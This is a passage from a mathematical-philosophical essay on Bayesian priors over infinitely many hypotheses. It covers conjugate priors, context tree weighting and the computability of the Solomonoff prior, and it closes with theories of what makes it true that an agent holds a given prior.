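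The uniform prior belongs to the Beta family, whose densities are proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1) for positive α and β. Each head adds one to α and each tail adds one to β, so the posterior is always another Beta distribution. The probability of heads on the next toss is (h + α)/(n + α + β). This is Laplace's rule when α = β = 1 and the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimate when α = β = 1/2. In the example, the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimate is 7.5/11, or about 0.68.

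We could also start from Laplace's rule, without mentioning biases. The rule assigns consistent probabilities to all finite strings, so the extension theorem gives a unique countably additive prior over infinite sequences. Under that prior, the proportion of heads converges with probability one, and its limit is uniformly distributed. The one-line rule and the uniform prior over biases describe the same probabilities.

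The two counters take little memory, but they grow with the data. Counting up to a million takes 20 bits per counter, and doubling the number of observations to be counted requires at most one more bit in each. No machine with a fixed number of internal states could follow Laplace's rule forever. After k heads and no tails, the rule gives tails a probability of 1/(k + 2), which is different for every k, so the machine would need a different state for each. A bounded agent can follow the rule exactly until its counters are full.

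### Categories that appear as needed

The Dirichlet process is a prior for situations where the number of possible outcomes may be unknown, such as recording the species of birds in a forest. One way to describe it starts with a stick of length 1, which represents the total probability. A random fraction of the stick goes to one species, a random fraction of what is left goes to another, and so on forever. Each fraction has a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and α, and each piece gets a label from a "base distribution". The agent chooses the base distribution and α, which must be positive. A single hypothesis is therefore an infinite list of lengths and labels.

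With α = 1 the fractions are uniform, and the average lengths of the pieces follow the halving rule (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on). The lengths in any particular stick may differ quite a bit from these averages.

Averaging over all the ways to break the stick gives a simple urn scheme, so the agent never has to break one. After n birds, the next bird belongs to a species seen k times with probability k/(n + α), and to a new species with probability α/(n + α). For example, if α = 1 and the agent has seen five birds of one species, three of another and two of a third, the probabilities for these species are 5/11, 3/11 and 2/11, and the probability of a new species is 1/11. The agent creates a counter for a species only when it first sees a bird of that species.

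When α = 1, the two descriptions give the same probability S that the first two birds are of the same species. Let V be the fraction of the stick broken off first. Both birds belong to that piece with probability V², which averages 1/3. Both belong to the rest of the stick with probability (1 − V)², which also averages 1/3, and in that case they match with probability S, because the rest is broken in the same way as the whole stick. So S = 1/3 + S/3, which gives S = 1/2. In the urn scheme, the second bird matches the first with probability 1/(1 + 1), which is also 1/2.

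The number of counters grows slowly. With α = 1, the expected number of species after n birds is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is about 7.5 after a thousand birds and 14.4 after a million.

The same process works as a prior for Lopez-Wild's problem of estimating a distribution without assuming its shape. Suppose α = 2, the base distribution is uniform from 0 to 100, and 6 of 8 measurements are below 50. The base distribution counts as α extra measurements, half of them below 50, so the next measurement is below 50 with probability (1 + 6)/(2 + 8) = 0.7, which is Laplace's rule applied to this one question.

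All this assumes that the agent can see which category each observation belongs to. If the categories are hidden, as when a biologist has only wing lengths and suspects they come from several species, a direct calculation has to consider every way of grouping the data. There are 115,975 ways to group ten observations, and about 5 × 10¹³ ways to group twenty. Statisticians therefore usually draw samples from the posterior. The agent still has an exact finite description of the prior, but no longer has a fast way to update it exactly.

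### Unknown functions

A Gaussian process is a prior over functions, such as the temperature at every moment of a day. Saad and colleagues define one by a mean function, which gives the expected value at each point, and a covariance function, which determines how strongly the values at any two points vary together. Both can be short formulas. Together, they determine a joint Gaussian distribution over the values at any finite set of points. These distributions are consistent with each other, so the extension theorem applies, in the version Chin proves for sequences of real numbers.

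Suppose the mean is 0 everywhere and the covariance between the values at x and y is e^(−(x − y)²/2), so each value has variance 1. If the agent observes that the function equals 2 at x = 0, the expected value at x = 1 becomes 2 × e^(−1/2), or about 1.21, and the variance there falls to 1 − e⁻¹, or about 0.63. At x = 3 the observation has almost no effect, raising the expected value only to about 0.02. The agent can make these predictions for any point without representing the rest of the function.

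With n observations, the agent has to solve n linear equations in n unknowns. The standard method stores about n² numbers and takes about n³/3 multiplications, so doubling the data makes the calculation take about eight times as long. A thousand observations take roughly 3 × 10⁸ multiplications, and ten thousand take 3 × 10¹¹. Some covariance functions require much less computation. With e^(−|x − y|), for example, an agent that observes the function without error and wants to forecast its future needs only the latest value. The computation needed to use a Gaussian process therefore depends on the covariance function and the amount of data, although there are uncountably many possible functions in every case.

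### Averaging over 458,330 structures

In some sequences, the probability of the next symbol depends on the symbols before it, and the agent doesn't know how far back to look. *The Context-Tree Weighting Method* (Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens, 1995) averages exactly over an enormous number of possible answers, each represented by a tree. In one such tree, the bias depends only on the last bit if that bit was 1, and on the last two bits if it was 0. This tree has three leaves, 1, 00 and 10 (written with the most recent bit on the right), each with its own bias.

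A tree that looks back at most D bits either has no branches or splits into two smaller trees, each of which looks back at most D − 1 further bits. So the number of trees for each maximum depth is the square of the previous number, plus one. For maximum depths 0 to 5, the numbers are 1, 2, 5, 26, 677 and 458,330. A tree of depth 5 can have up to 32 leaves, and the bias at each leaf can be any real number from 0 to 1.

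The prior generates trees the way a grammar generates sentences, with a fair coin flip at each node above the maximum depth determining whether the node splits or stops. With a maximum depth of 3, the three-leaf tree takes five flips, two for splits and three for stops, so its prior probability is (1/2)^5 = 1/32. Each leaf's bias has an independent Beta prior with α = β = 1/2.

The method assigns two numbers to each context s. One is Pₑ(s), the probability of the bits that have followed s if s is a leaf with a single unknown bias. This depends only on how many 0s and 1s have followed s. The other is P_w(s), the probability of the same bits averaged over every possible tree from s downwards. At the maximum depth the two are equal. Everywhere else,

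P_w(s) = ½ Pₑ(s) + ½ P_w(0s) × P_w(1s)

where 0s and 1s are the two contexts that look one bit further back. The first term covers the case where the tree stops at s, and the second covers every way of splitting.

A single product can cover every way of splitting because of the distributive law. If the possible trees on one branch have weighted probabilities A and B, and those on the other have C and D, then (A + B)(C + D) = AC + AD + BC + BD. Two additions and one multiplication give the total for all four combinations. At depth 5, each branch below the root has 677 possible trees, so one multiplication at the root covers 677 × 677 = 458,329 combinations. The only other possible tree is the one that does not split at the root.

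Willems and colleagues work through an example with a maximum depth of 3, in which the bits 0110100 follow the earlier bits 010. Starting from the longest contexts, the recursion gives:

| Context | 0s and 1s that followed | Pₑ | Product of branches | P_w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 and 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 2 and 1 | 1/16 | 3/16 | 1/8 |
| 01 | 1 and 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 11 | 1 and 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
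| 0 | 2 and 2 | 3/128 | 1/16 | 11/256 |
| 1 | 2 and 1 | 1/16 | 3/32 | 5/64 |
| Root (no context) | 4 and 3 | 5/2048 | 55/16384 | 95/32768 |

The last entry, 95/32768, is the exact probability of the seven bits, averaged over all 26 trees and all their biases. *Bayesian context trees* (Kontoyiannis, Mertzanis and colleagues, 2020) proves that the recursion is exact for any finite alphabet and any maximum depth.

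To predict the next bit, the agent updates only the nodes whose contexts match the latest bits: 100, 00, 0 and the root. The other nodes stay the same because the new bit does not follow their contexts. The value at the root becomes 40/32768 if the next bit is 0 and 55/32768 if it is 1, so the probability of a 1 is 55/(40 + 55), or about 0.58, although there have been more 0s than 1s. The context 00 had occurred only once before, and a 1 followed it. With a maximum depth of 5, six contexts match, one for each length from 0 to 5.

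The agent can also compute the posterior probability of an individual tree. Kontoyiannis and colleagues multiply the tree's prior probability by the values of Pₑ at its leaves and divide by the value at the root. The tree that ignores context has a posterior probability of 40/95, or about 42%, and the three-leaf tree has 2/95, or about 2%. The researchers also used the method on a recording of nerve-cell activity with about four million samples, looking back up to 1,500 steps.

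These operation counts leave out the length of the numbers. Willems and colleagues assume infinitely precise arithmetic and acknowledge that exact fractions need more digits as the data grow. An agent that works to a fixed precision only approximates the average.

The prior does not need a maximum depth. If a fair coin decides every split without a depth limit, the trees follow Chi and Geman's grammar with p = 1/2, the largest value for which the weights sum to one. The prior then covers infinitely many trees, but the recursion still needs only finitely many nodes. A branch without data has the value 1. A context that has occurred only once has the value 1/2, however far the tree extends below it, because ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½. The agent therefore only has to look back far enough to tell its past contexts apart. Willems and colleagues report a version without a depth limit that does not require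 the bits before the record began and whose storage grows linearly with the length of the data.

The method depends on the prior's structure. *Context Tree Prior Distributions based on Node Weighting with exact Bayes Factors* (2026) stresses that the choice of prior over trees is closely tied to whether the average is tractable. Some priors other than the fair coin also work. Willems and colleagues can make all 677 trees of depth 4 equally likely by stopping with probability 1/677 at the root, 1/26 at the next level, then 1/5 and then 1/2. But if the prior required leaves on opposite sides of the tree to have the same bias, the two branches would no longer be independent, and multiplying their averages would give the wrong answer.

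### When is a fixed summary enough?

Two counters are enough for the coin however many tosses there are, while a Gaussian process may require keeping every observation. Statisticians call a summary "sufficient" if it preserves everything in the data that bears on which hypothesis is true. In the mid-1930s, Pitman, Koopman and Darmois independently found limits on which models have a sufficient summary that stays the same size as the data grow.

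Fixed-size summaries exist for exponential families, in which the probability or density of an observation x has the form

p(x | θ) = h(x) × exp(η(θ) · T(x) − A(θ))

Here T(x) is a fixed-length list of numbers computed from the observation x. Multiplying the probabilities of independent observations adds their values of T, so the agent only needs to keep running totals and the number of observations. For a coin, T(x) is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. For a Gaussian with unknown mean and variance, T(x) contains x and x².

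The theorem concerns independent observations from the same unknown distribution. If its density is smooth, the range of possible observations is the same for every θ, and some fixed number of continuous summaries is sufficient however large the sample becomes, then the distributions must form an exponential family. The conclusion can fail if the range depends on θ. For example, when observations are uniform between 0 and an unknown θ, the largest one is a sufficient summary of any sample of known size, but the distributions don't form an exponential family. The summaries must be continuous because a single real number with unlimited digits could otherwise encode a whole list of others.

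A fixed-size summary of the data can fail, as it does for the Cauchy distribution. Its density is proportional to 1/(1 + (x − θ)²), where θ is the unknown center. The likelihood of n observations is proportional to 1 divided by the product of the terms 1 + (xᵢ − θ)². As a function of θ, this product is a polynomial with the complex roots xᵢ ± i, so it determines every observation. If the prior spreads over a range of values for θ, samples that differ in more than order give different posteriors, so the agent has to remember every observation.

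This problem arises only with infinitely many hypotheses. With 1,000 possible centers, the agent could store a weight for each and update them all after every observation, whatever the shape of the distribution. With infinitely many, it needs a formula that updates all the weights together, and exponential families provide one.

A small summary of the data doesn't guarantee that predictions are easy to calculate. For coin flips, the counts of heads and tails are a sufficient summary under any prior over the coin's bias, because the likelihood depends only on those counts. With a Beta prior, a formula turns the counts into a prediction. Other priors may require a difficult integral, and for priors with no computable form, no program could produce the predictions from the counts.

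These cases show that an agent can use a prior over infinitely many hypotheses without storing each one separately, which answers the objection that a finite head has no room for them. The agent with two counters represents none of the biases separately, yet it predicts exactly as the uniform prior requires because all sequences with the same numbers of heads and tails are equally likely. Context tree weighting relies on independent branches, and Gaussian processes rely on the algebra of Gaussian distributions. An agent whose prior lacks such structure may have a complete description of it but still have to approximate its predictions. Even the exact methods need more memory as the data accumulate, so a bounded agent can use them exactly only up to some amount of data. An agent's use of a convenient rule also doesn't establish whether it believes the corresponding prior.

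## Which priors can be described but not computed?

The Solomonoff prior has a one-line definition, but no program can compute it. Ray Solomonoff proposed the idea in 1964 as a starting point for predicting data of any kind. To define it, imagine a computer that reads random bits as its program and prints bits as it goes, without ever erasing one. The prior probability of a string x is the probability that the output begins with x. Random bits start with a particular program p with probability 2^−|p|, where |p| is the program's length, so Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, write the prior as

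M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|

The sum covers every program p that makes the computer print x, whatever it prints afterwards, provided the computer needs all of p's bits to print x. Without this condition, the sum would count some random inputs more than once.

Suppose a toy computer runs three kinds of program. If the first bit is 0, it prints 0000… forever. If the first two bits are 10, it prints 0101… forever, and if they are 11, it copies the rest of its input. The programs whose output starts with 01 are 10 and 1101, so M(01) = 1/4 + 1/16 = 5/16. The programs whose output starts with 010 are 10 and 11010, so M(010) = 1/4 + 1/32 = 9/32. After 01, the probability that the next bit is 0 is M(010)/M(01) = 0.9. The prior gives continued alternation a high probability because the program for that pattern is shorter than the programs that copy the data.

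The Solomonoff prior uses a universal computer, which can imitate any other computer. There are many universal computers, and each has its own version of the prior. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that, for any given string, two versions can give probabilities whose ratio is as large as we like.

All the versions can learn any pattern that a program can generate. Suppose a 100-bit program prints an endless sequence. M gives the first n bits of that sequence a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, however large n is. That probability is the product of the probabilities M gives to each bit in turn, so it shrinks by at least a third whenever M gives the correct next bit a probability below 2/3. This can happen at most 170 times, because (2/3)¹⁷¹ is less than 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The same reasoning works for any threshold below 1, so the predictions converge on the correct bits. Rathmanner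 and Hutter suggest that Solomonoff may have solved the problem of formalizing optimal inductive inference.

### Approaching the Solomonoff prior from below

We can approach M(1) from below by running more and more programs for more and more steps. Whenever a program p prints 1 as its first bit, we add 2^−|p| to a running total. The total never falls and eventually comes as close to M(1) as we like, so M is lower semicomputable. But we can't tell how close the total is.

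For example, suppose a 10-bit program searches for an odd number that equals the sum of its smaller divisors, and prints 1 if it finds one. After a trillion steps, it has printed nothing. If it ever prints 1, it adds 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001, to M(1). A proof might show whether this particular program will print 1, but no procedure can determine this for every program.

Lower bounds would be enough to compute an ordinary prior. If P(0) is at least 0.39 and P(1) is at least 0.60, then P(1) is between 0.60 and 0.61, because the two add up to 1. But M(0) and M(1) add up to less than 1, because some programs never print anything. We don't know how much probability those programs take up, so a lower bound on M(0) doesn't give us a tight upper bound on M(1). Mathematicians call a function whose probabilities can add up to less than 1 like this a semimeasure.

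The prior's predictions are harder to compute than the prior itself. The probability that a 1 follows x is M(x1)/M(x), and our running totals for both numbers keep rising. Suppose the totals are 0.006 for x1 and 0.010 for x, which gives a ratio of 0.6. If a program with weight 0.005 then prints x followed by 0, the total for x rises to 0.015 and the ratio falls to 0.4. If another program with the same weight prints x followed by 1, both totals rise and the ratio climbs to 0.55. These estimates converge on the right answer, but we never know how far off they are, or even whether they are too high or too low. A quantity that a program can approach in this way is called limit computable. Leike and Hutter prove that the predictions are limit computable and that no program can approach them from one side only.

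These categories belong to the arithmetical hierarchy, which classifies questions by how "there is" and "for every" alternate in them. M(x) exceeds 0.3 if there is a stage at which the running total exceeds 0.3, so one "there is" is enough. We could try to stop the loss of probability by counting only programs that print forever. Identifying those programs is a harder kind of question, because a program prints forever only if, for every n, there is a step by which it has printed n bits. Leike and Hutter show that for some universal computers, this version of the prior is not even limit computable. Solomonoff instead rescaled M(x0) and M(x1) at each step so that no probability is lost. The rescaled prior is limit computable but no longer lower semicomputable.

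### No computable prior covers every computable sequence

Every computable prior gives a weight of zero to some computable sequence, so no agent with a computable prior can learn every computable sequence.

To prove this, we start with any computable prior. We can assume it gives every finite string a positive probability. If it gave some string probability zero, it would also give probability zero to every sequence that begins with that string, and some of those sequences are computable. We build a sequence one bit at a time. At each step, a program computes the probability that the next bit is 0, given the bits so far, to within 0.05. If the estimate is below 0.6, the true probability is below 0.65, and we write 0. Otherwise, the true probability of 0 is at least 0.55, so the probability of 1 is at most 0.45, and we write 1. In both cases, the prior gave the bit we wrote a probability of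 less than 2/3.

The first n bits therefore have a probability below (2/3)ⁿ, which is about 0.017 for n = 10 and 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ for n = 100. The weight of the whole sequence can't exceed the probability of any of its beginnings, so it is zero. But the sequence is computable, because we have just described a program that writes it. (The proof uses 2/3 instead of 1/2 because a program can't always tell which side of 1/2 a number is on. If the number is exactly 1/2, no approximation will settle the question.)

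Laplace's rule of succession gives exact fractions, so we can build a sequence by always writing the less likely bit, or 0 when there is a tie. The result is 010101…. Someone who follows Laplace's rule never gives the next bit of this sequence a probability above 1/2, however long it has been alternating. Giving the alternating sequence a weight of 0.1 and scaling down the rest of the prior would fix this case, but the new prior is also computable, so the same construction produces another sequence that it fails to predict.

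A computable prior can still cover many sequences. Suppose we allow each program 2ⁿ steps to compute its n-th bit, and write 0 if it runs out of time. Every program then produces an infinite sequence, and we can give the k-th program's sequence a weight of 2⁻ᵏ. This prior is computable and gives positive weight to every sequence that some program can compute within the time limit. The sequence that the proof constructs for this prior takes longer to compute. Belot notes that, in general, the sets of sequences a computable prior can learn are, in a sense, the ones that programs can compute quickly.

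The proof derives from an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against the inductive logic of Rudolf Carnap, who wanted formal rules for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, explains that Putnam thought Carnap was trying to specify a universal learning machine. Putnam required such a machine to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, and he proved that no machine can meet both requirements.

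The Solomonoff prior M doesn't miss any computable sequence, so it can't be computable. The proof applies to M even though M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x), because it only requires that they not add up to more. Running Solomonoff's programs for a limited time gives a computable prior, so that prior must miss some computable sequence.

Sterkenburg uses a similar argument to show that no program can approach the Solomonoff predictions from below. If one could, we could search for a number of 1s after which the program's lower bound for another 1 passes 1/2, write that many 1s and then a 0, and keep repeating these steps, extending the same sequence. Each search would succeed, because a sequence that continued with 1s forever would be computable and the prior would learn it. The resulting sequence would be computable, but the prior would infinitely often give the wrong bit a probability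 above 1/2. This is impossible, because the prior learns every computable sequence.

### Chance and non-computable credence

In *Unprincipled*, Belot (2023) applies this result to the philosopher David Lewis's account of chance. On Lewis's view, the chances in a world are those given by the theory that best balances simplicity with informativeness about its events. Lewis also held that credence should follow chance. For example, someone who knows only that a ball has a 0.95 chance of being red should believe to degree 0.95 that it is red.

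Belot considers simple worlds whose whole history is an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. A law of chance is a probability distribution over these histories. The rule that credence should follow chance requires a prior, conditional on each law, to match that law's probabilities. The prior must also give every law a positive probability, because Bayes' rule would otherwise divide by zero.

In *That Does Not Compute*, Belot adds two assumptions. The first is that every computable history has a law of chance, because a short program summarizes it very well. The second is that a history must look random by the standards of its own law, so it can't have a feature that a program can specify but the law gives probability zero. A program can specify a computable history exactly, so the history's law must give it a positive probability. If the prior gives the law a probability of 0.01, and the law gives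 the history a probability of 0.5, then the prior gives the history at least 0.005. A prior that follows the rule must therefore give positive weight to every computable history, which no computable prior does.

Belot's longer paper finds that no computable prior can satisfy the rule for any of the five simple theories of chance it considers. One of these theories includes, for every history, a law that gives that history probability 1. This makes uncountably many laws, so no prior, computable or not, can give all of them a positive probability.

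Giving up countable additivity doesn't avoid the conclusion, because a countably additive prior would agree with the new prior about every finite string and give the computable histories positive weight. We could instead require only that predictions converge to the chances. Laplace's uniform prior meets this requirement for coins with a fixed computable bias, but no computable prior meets it for every computable history. We could also say that histories that are hard to compute have no laws of chance. Belot worries that any such limit would be arbitrary, because a computable prior that can learn one set of histories can always be extended to learn finitely many more. He thinks we should revise the account of chance or the rule about credence before we accept that rationality requires a non-computable prior.

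### Priors over arithmetic

Some priors over mathematical claims are even further from computable. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) studies priors over the sentences of arithmetic that give probability 1 to everything the standard axioms prove. A natural further condition is that, as n grows, the probability that all numbers up to n have a property should converge to the probability that every number has it.

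This condition makes the prior assign probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. Take the claim that no odd number equals the sum of its smaller divisors. For any particular number, a calculation proves whether it is an exception. If there are no exceptions, the claim restricted to numbers up to n has probability 1 for every n, so the limit is also 1. If there is an exception, the probability drops to 0 when n reaches it. The same reasoning extends step by step to more complicated claims. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines the set of true arithmetical sentences. So no formula of arithmetic defines this prior, which therefore lies outside the arithmetical hierarchy, although we can describe it in English.

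Limit-computable priors exist if we drop the condition on limits. We can construct one by going through the sentences in order and accepting each one unless its negation follows from the axioms and the sentences already accepted. Accepted sentences get probability 1 and the others get 0. A program can approach this prior by provisionally accepting sentences and changing its answers when it finds a proof that it should have rejected one. Mercier and colleagues average several such priors, which gives intermediate probabilities that change with evidence.

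They also prove that none of these priors is computable. If one were, a program could go through the sentences and accept each one or its negation, keeping the joint probability of everything accepted positive. The accepted sentences would be consistent, include the axioms and settle every question in arithmetic, and a program could decide whether any given sentence was among them. J. Barkley Rosser's strengthening of Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules this out.

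Mercier and colleagues doubt that a limit-computable prior is much use to a finite reasoner. Statisticians also rely on results about limits, but they often know how fast their estimates improve as the sample grows. For a program that approximates a limit-computable prior, there is no guarantee of how long it must run before its guesses become accurate.

### Computable priors that resist updating

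A simple example from Ackerman and colleagues shows how a computable prior can have a non-computable posterior. A fair coin determines how to choose a number X between 0 and 1. If the coin lands heads, X comes from a numbered list of all the fractions, and if it lands tails, X is uniformly random. A uniformly random number has probability zero of being a fraction, so given the exact value of X, the probability of heads is 1 if X is a fraction and 0 otherwise. But a program that reads the digits of X can never safely return an answer, because any finite string of digits, such as 0.333333, could be the start of a fraction or of a number that isn't one.

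In this example, the posterior jumps between 0 and 1 however small the change in X. The paper's main construction shows that conditioning can be non-computable even without such jumps. It first picks Turing machine number n with probability (4/5) × (1/5)ⁿ, for n = 0, 1, 2, …. It then writes the binary digits of X one at a time, running the machine for one more step before each digit. Each digit is a fair coin flip, except that if the machine halts at step k, digit k is 0 with probability 2/3. A program can compute the joint probability of any machine and any finite string of initial digits by running the machine for as many steps as there are digits.

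Suppose we learn X exactly and want to know which machine produced it. To simplify, compare a machine A that obviously never halts with another machine B, and give each a prior probability of 1/2. If B never halts, both machines produce uniformly random digits, so B's posterior probability stays at 1/2. If B halts at step k, its posterior is 4/7 when digit k is 0 and 2/5 when it is 1. A program that could compute the posterior for X = 1/3 (0.010101… in binary) could therefore determine whether any given machine ever halts. Turing proved that no program can do this. Ackerman and colleagues prove the stronger result that no program can compute the posterior on any set of values of X with probability above 5/6.

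An agent that reads only the first thousand digits can compute its posterior, because that evidence has a positive probability. But if B halts at step 5,000, the evidence appears only in digit 5,000. The posteriors after each digit converge to the exact one, so the exact posterior is limit computable, but the agent can't tell when they are close. This result limits only the idealized exact update, because a bounded agent never reads infinitely many digits.

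Suitable noise in the measurement also removes the problem, because it hides the later digits. When a machine halts at step 20, the probability density of X alternates between 4/3 and 2/3 in stripes about a millionth wide. A bell-shaped measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.001 blurs these stripes until the density is almost the same as for a machine that never halts. A program therefore needs to run each machine for only a small number of steps. But Ackerman and colleagues show that no program can determine how small the noise must be for the blurred posterior to be within a given distance of the exact one.

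More generally, Bayes' rule is computable when a single program can compute the density that each hypothesis gives the observation, and these densities are all positive and never exceed some fixed bound. The construction above does not meet this condition because computing B's density requires knowing whether B halts.

### Computable but too expensive

Bayesian networks are another finite case, besides one-way functions, in which updating can take too long. A Bayesian network describes a joint distribution by listing, for each variable, its probabilities given the few variables it depends on. A network of 300 yes-or-no variables, each depending on at most three others, needs at most 2,400 numbers, while a full table of the joint distribution would have 2³⁰⁰ entries, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

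Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. A method that was fast for every network could therefore be used to quickly solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. If P ≠ NP, as is usually assumed, no such method exists.

We can turn a logical puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to the letters of a formula, such as "(a or not b) and (b or c)", makes the formula true. We set each letter by a fair coin flip, then add variables that compute whether each part of the formula is true and whether the whole formula is. With n letters, the probability that the formula is true equals the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ. If we could compute this probability exactly, we could therefore tell whether the puzzle has a solution.

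We can easily approximate this probability by simulating the network ten thousand times. The proportion of runs in which the formula is true will usually be within 0.01 of the right answer. But Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating a probability to a guaranteed accuracy is also NP-hard when we condition on evidence.

To see why, we add an alarm and another fair coin to the network. If this coin lands heads, the alarm rings when the formula is true. If it lands tails, the alarm rings only when 2n further coins all land heads, which has probability 1/4ⁿ. Suppose the alarm rings. If the puzzle has no solution, the added coin must have landed tails. If there is at least one solution, the probability that it landed heads is at least 1/(1 + 2⁻ⁿ), which is over 0.999 for ten letters or more. We could therefore work out whether the puzzle has a solution from any estimate within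 0.4 of the true posterior. Simulation is little help, because with 300 letters and only a few solutions, the alarm would almost never ring.

These results concern the hardest networks. Many others have a structure that makes inference fast, as the independent branches do in context tree weighting.

### From definable to affordable

These examples can be ranked by how well an agent can compute them. The hardest are priors that we can define but that no program can approximate, even in the limit. With a limit-computable prior, an agent can make guesses that eventually become accurate, though it doesn't know when. With a lower semicomputable prior, it also has guaranteed lower bounds on the probabilities. With a computable prior, it can calculate probabilities to any accuracy it chooses, and with the easiest priors it can do so within the time and memory it has.

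| Example | The prior | The posterior or predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty of every arithmetical truth | Definable, but not in arithmetic | Definable, but not in arithmetic |
| Averages of limit-computable priors over arithmetic | Limit computable | Limit computable |
| Solomonoff prior | Lower semicomputable | Limit computable |
| Turing machine and exact real number | Computable | Limit computable |
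| Hard Bayesian network | Affordable for a full assignment of values | Computable, but not affordable |
| Coin with a uniform prior over its bias | Affordable | Affordable until the counters are full |

In three of these cases, it is harder to compute what the agent should believe after the evidence than to compute the prior itself.

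## What makes it true that an agent has one prior and not another?

An agent that predicts coin flips by Laplace's rule of succession needs only two counters, yet it predicts exactly as someone with a uniform prior over all possible biases of the coin would. Whether the agent has that prior depends on what it means to have one. A prior could be a rule or a set of numbers stored in the agent, the bets the agent would accept, the probabilities that make the best sense of all its choices, or the standards by which it weighs evidence. These accounts often agree about simple cases but disagree about infinite priors, because an agent acts on only finitely many of the prior's weights in its lifetime and something else has to determine the rest.

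### Stored rules

According to the representational theory of mind, which Jerry Fodor defended, believing something means having a sentence-like representation of it in the head that plays the right role in reasoning and action. On this view, an agent has a particular prior only if it stores that prior's probabilities, or a rule that generates them, and uses them when it updates. Storage alone is not enough, because someone can memorize the definition of the Solomonoff prior and never use it.

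Since one short rule can generate every weight, this account allows a bounded agent to have an infinite prior. It also distinguishes agents that behave alike. Suppose one machine stores two counters and the formula (h + 1)/(n + 2) for h heads in n tosses, while another stores a flat density over biases and integrates it after every toss. Both give heads a probability of 8/12 after 7 heads in 10 tosses, but only the second machine stores a prior over biases, since the first stores just a predictive distribution.

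### Bets

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti tied degrees of belief to betting. If someone would pay at most 30 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if it rains, their probability for rain is 0.3. They don't have to buy any tickets, as long as they would pay that much if offered one. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a more general version, in which saying that an agent has certain degrees of belief partly means that it is disposed to make certain choices.

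Simple bets reveal little about an agent's probabilities for hypotheses far down an infinite list. Suppose an agent has the halving prior over the single-tails device and bets in whole cents for prizes of up to a million dollars. Hypothesis 27 has a probability of 2⁻²⁷, so a million-dollar ticket on it is worth about three quarters of a cent, and the agent pays nothing for it or for a ticket on any later hypothesis.

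Dispositions to make conditional bets can fix the weights further down the list, but only as far as the agent could follow a run of heads. Suppose a ticket pays if tails comes on toss 27, and the seller refunds the price unless the first 26 tosses all land heads. The agent would pay half the prize for this ticket, because after 26 heads it gives tails a probability of 1/2. Someone who had ruled out every hypothesis after the 27th would pay the full prize.

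Offering a bet can also change the belief we wanted to measure. For example, someone might be 90% sure that they won't gamble today, but pay nothing for a ticket that pays out if they don't gamble, because buying it would be gambling. Eriksson and Rabinowicz argue in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* that this kind of problem is fundamental. Betting rates depend on how likely the agent thinks a claim would be if the agent bet on it, which can differ from how likely the agent thinks the claim is.

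### The best interpretation of an agent's choices

Ramsey, and later Leonard Savage, also proved theorems about an agent's preferences as a whole. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) describe the typical result in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*. If the preferences satisfy certain conditions, there is exactly one probability function, and one utility function up to a choice of scale, that together give expected utilities ranking the options as the agent does. One of the usual conditions is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Many philosophers and economists have taken the resulting probabilities to be the agent's degrees of belief.

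Savage's theorem can't show that a finite agent has an infinite prior, because it assumes infinitely many preferences to begin with. One of its conditions is that we can divide the possibilities into a finite number of parts, each as improbable as we like, for example by imagining more and more tosses of a fair coin. No finite set of possibilities satisfies this condition.

The uniqueness in these theorems also depends on describing the agent as maximizing expected utility, as Lyle Zynda pointed out in 2000. Suppose the theorem gives rain a probability of 0.3. We could instead use the formula 9p + 1 to say that the agent believes in rain to degree 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 10, and that it subtracts 1 and divides by 9 before weighing its options. This description predicts the same choices, but the new degrees of belief are not probabilities even after rescaling, because the degrees for rain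 and no rain, 3.7 and 7.3, add up to 11 instead of 10, the degree for certainty.

The theorem also assumes that a prize has the same value whatever else happens. If someone is indifferent between winning a dollar if it rains and winning a dollar if it stays dry, the theorem gives rain a probability of 1/2. But they might think rain has a probability of 1/3 and value the dollar twice as much if it rains.

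Even if only one probability function fits, Meacham and Weisberg don't think it has to describe the agent's beliefs. We can represent a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller without it being one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. The theorem would still give Holmes his old probabilities. A defender could reply that beliefs and preferences can't separate so completely, but the theorem doesn't prove that. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise notes that the theorems give no indication that the constructed probabilities must be the agent's own. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek concluded that we should treat degrees of belief as basic rather than define them in other terms.

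David Lewis thought we should look for the interpretation that fits how an agent responds to evidence, but he saw that many interpretations would fit equally well. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, gives an example with three possible worlds that nothing in the agent's evidence or behavior could tell apart:

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Total probability | Average value |
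|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation A: probability | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | |
| Interpretation A: value to the agent | 3 | 6 | 9 | | 7 |
| Interpretation B: probability | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | |
| Interpretation B: value to the agent | 7 | 7 | 5 | | 7 |

The agent can learn about or act on these worlds only as a group. Both interpretations give the group the same probability and average value, so they predict the same choices after any evidence.

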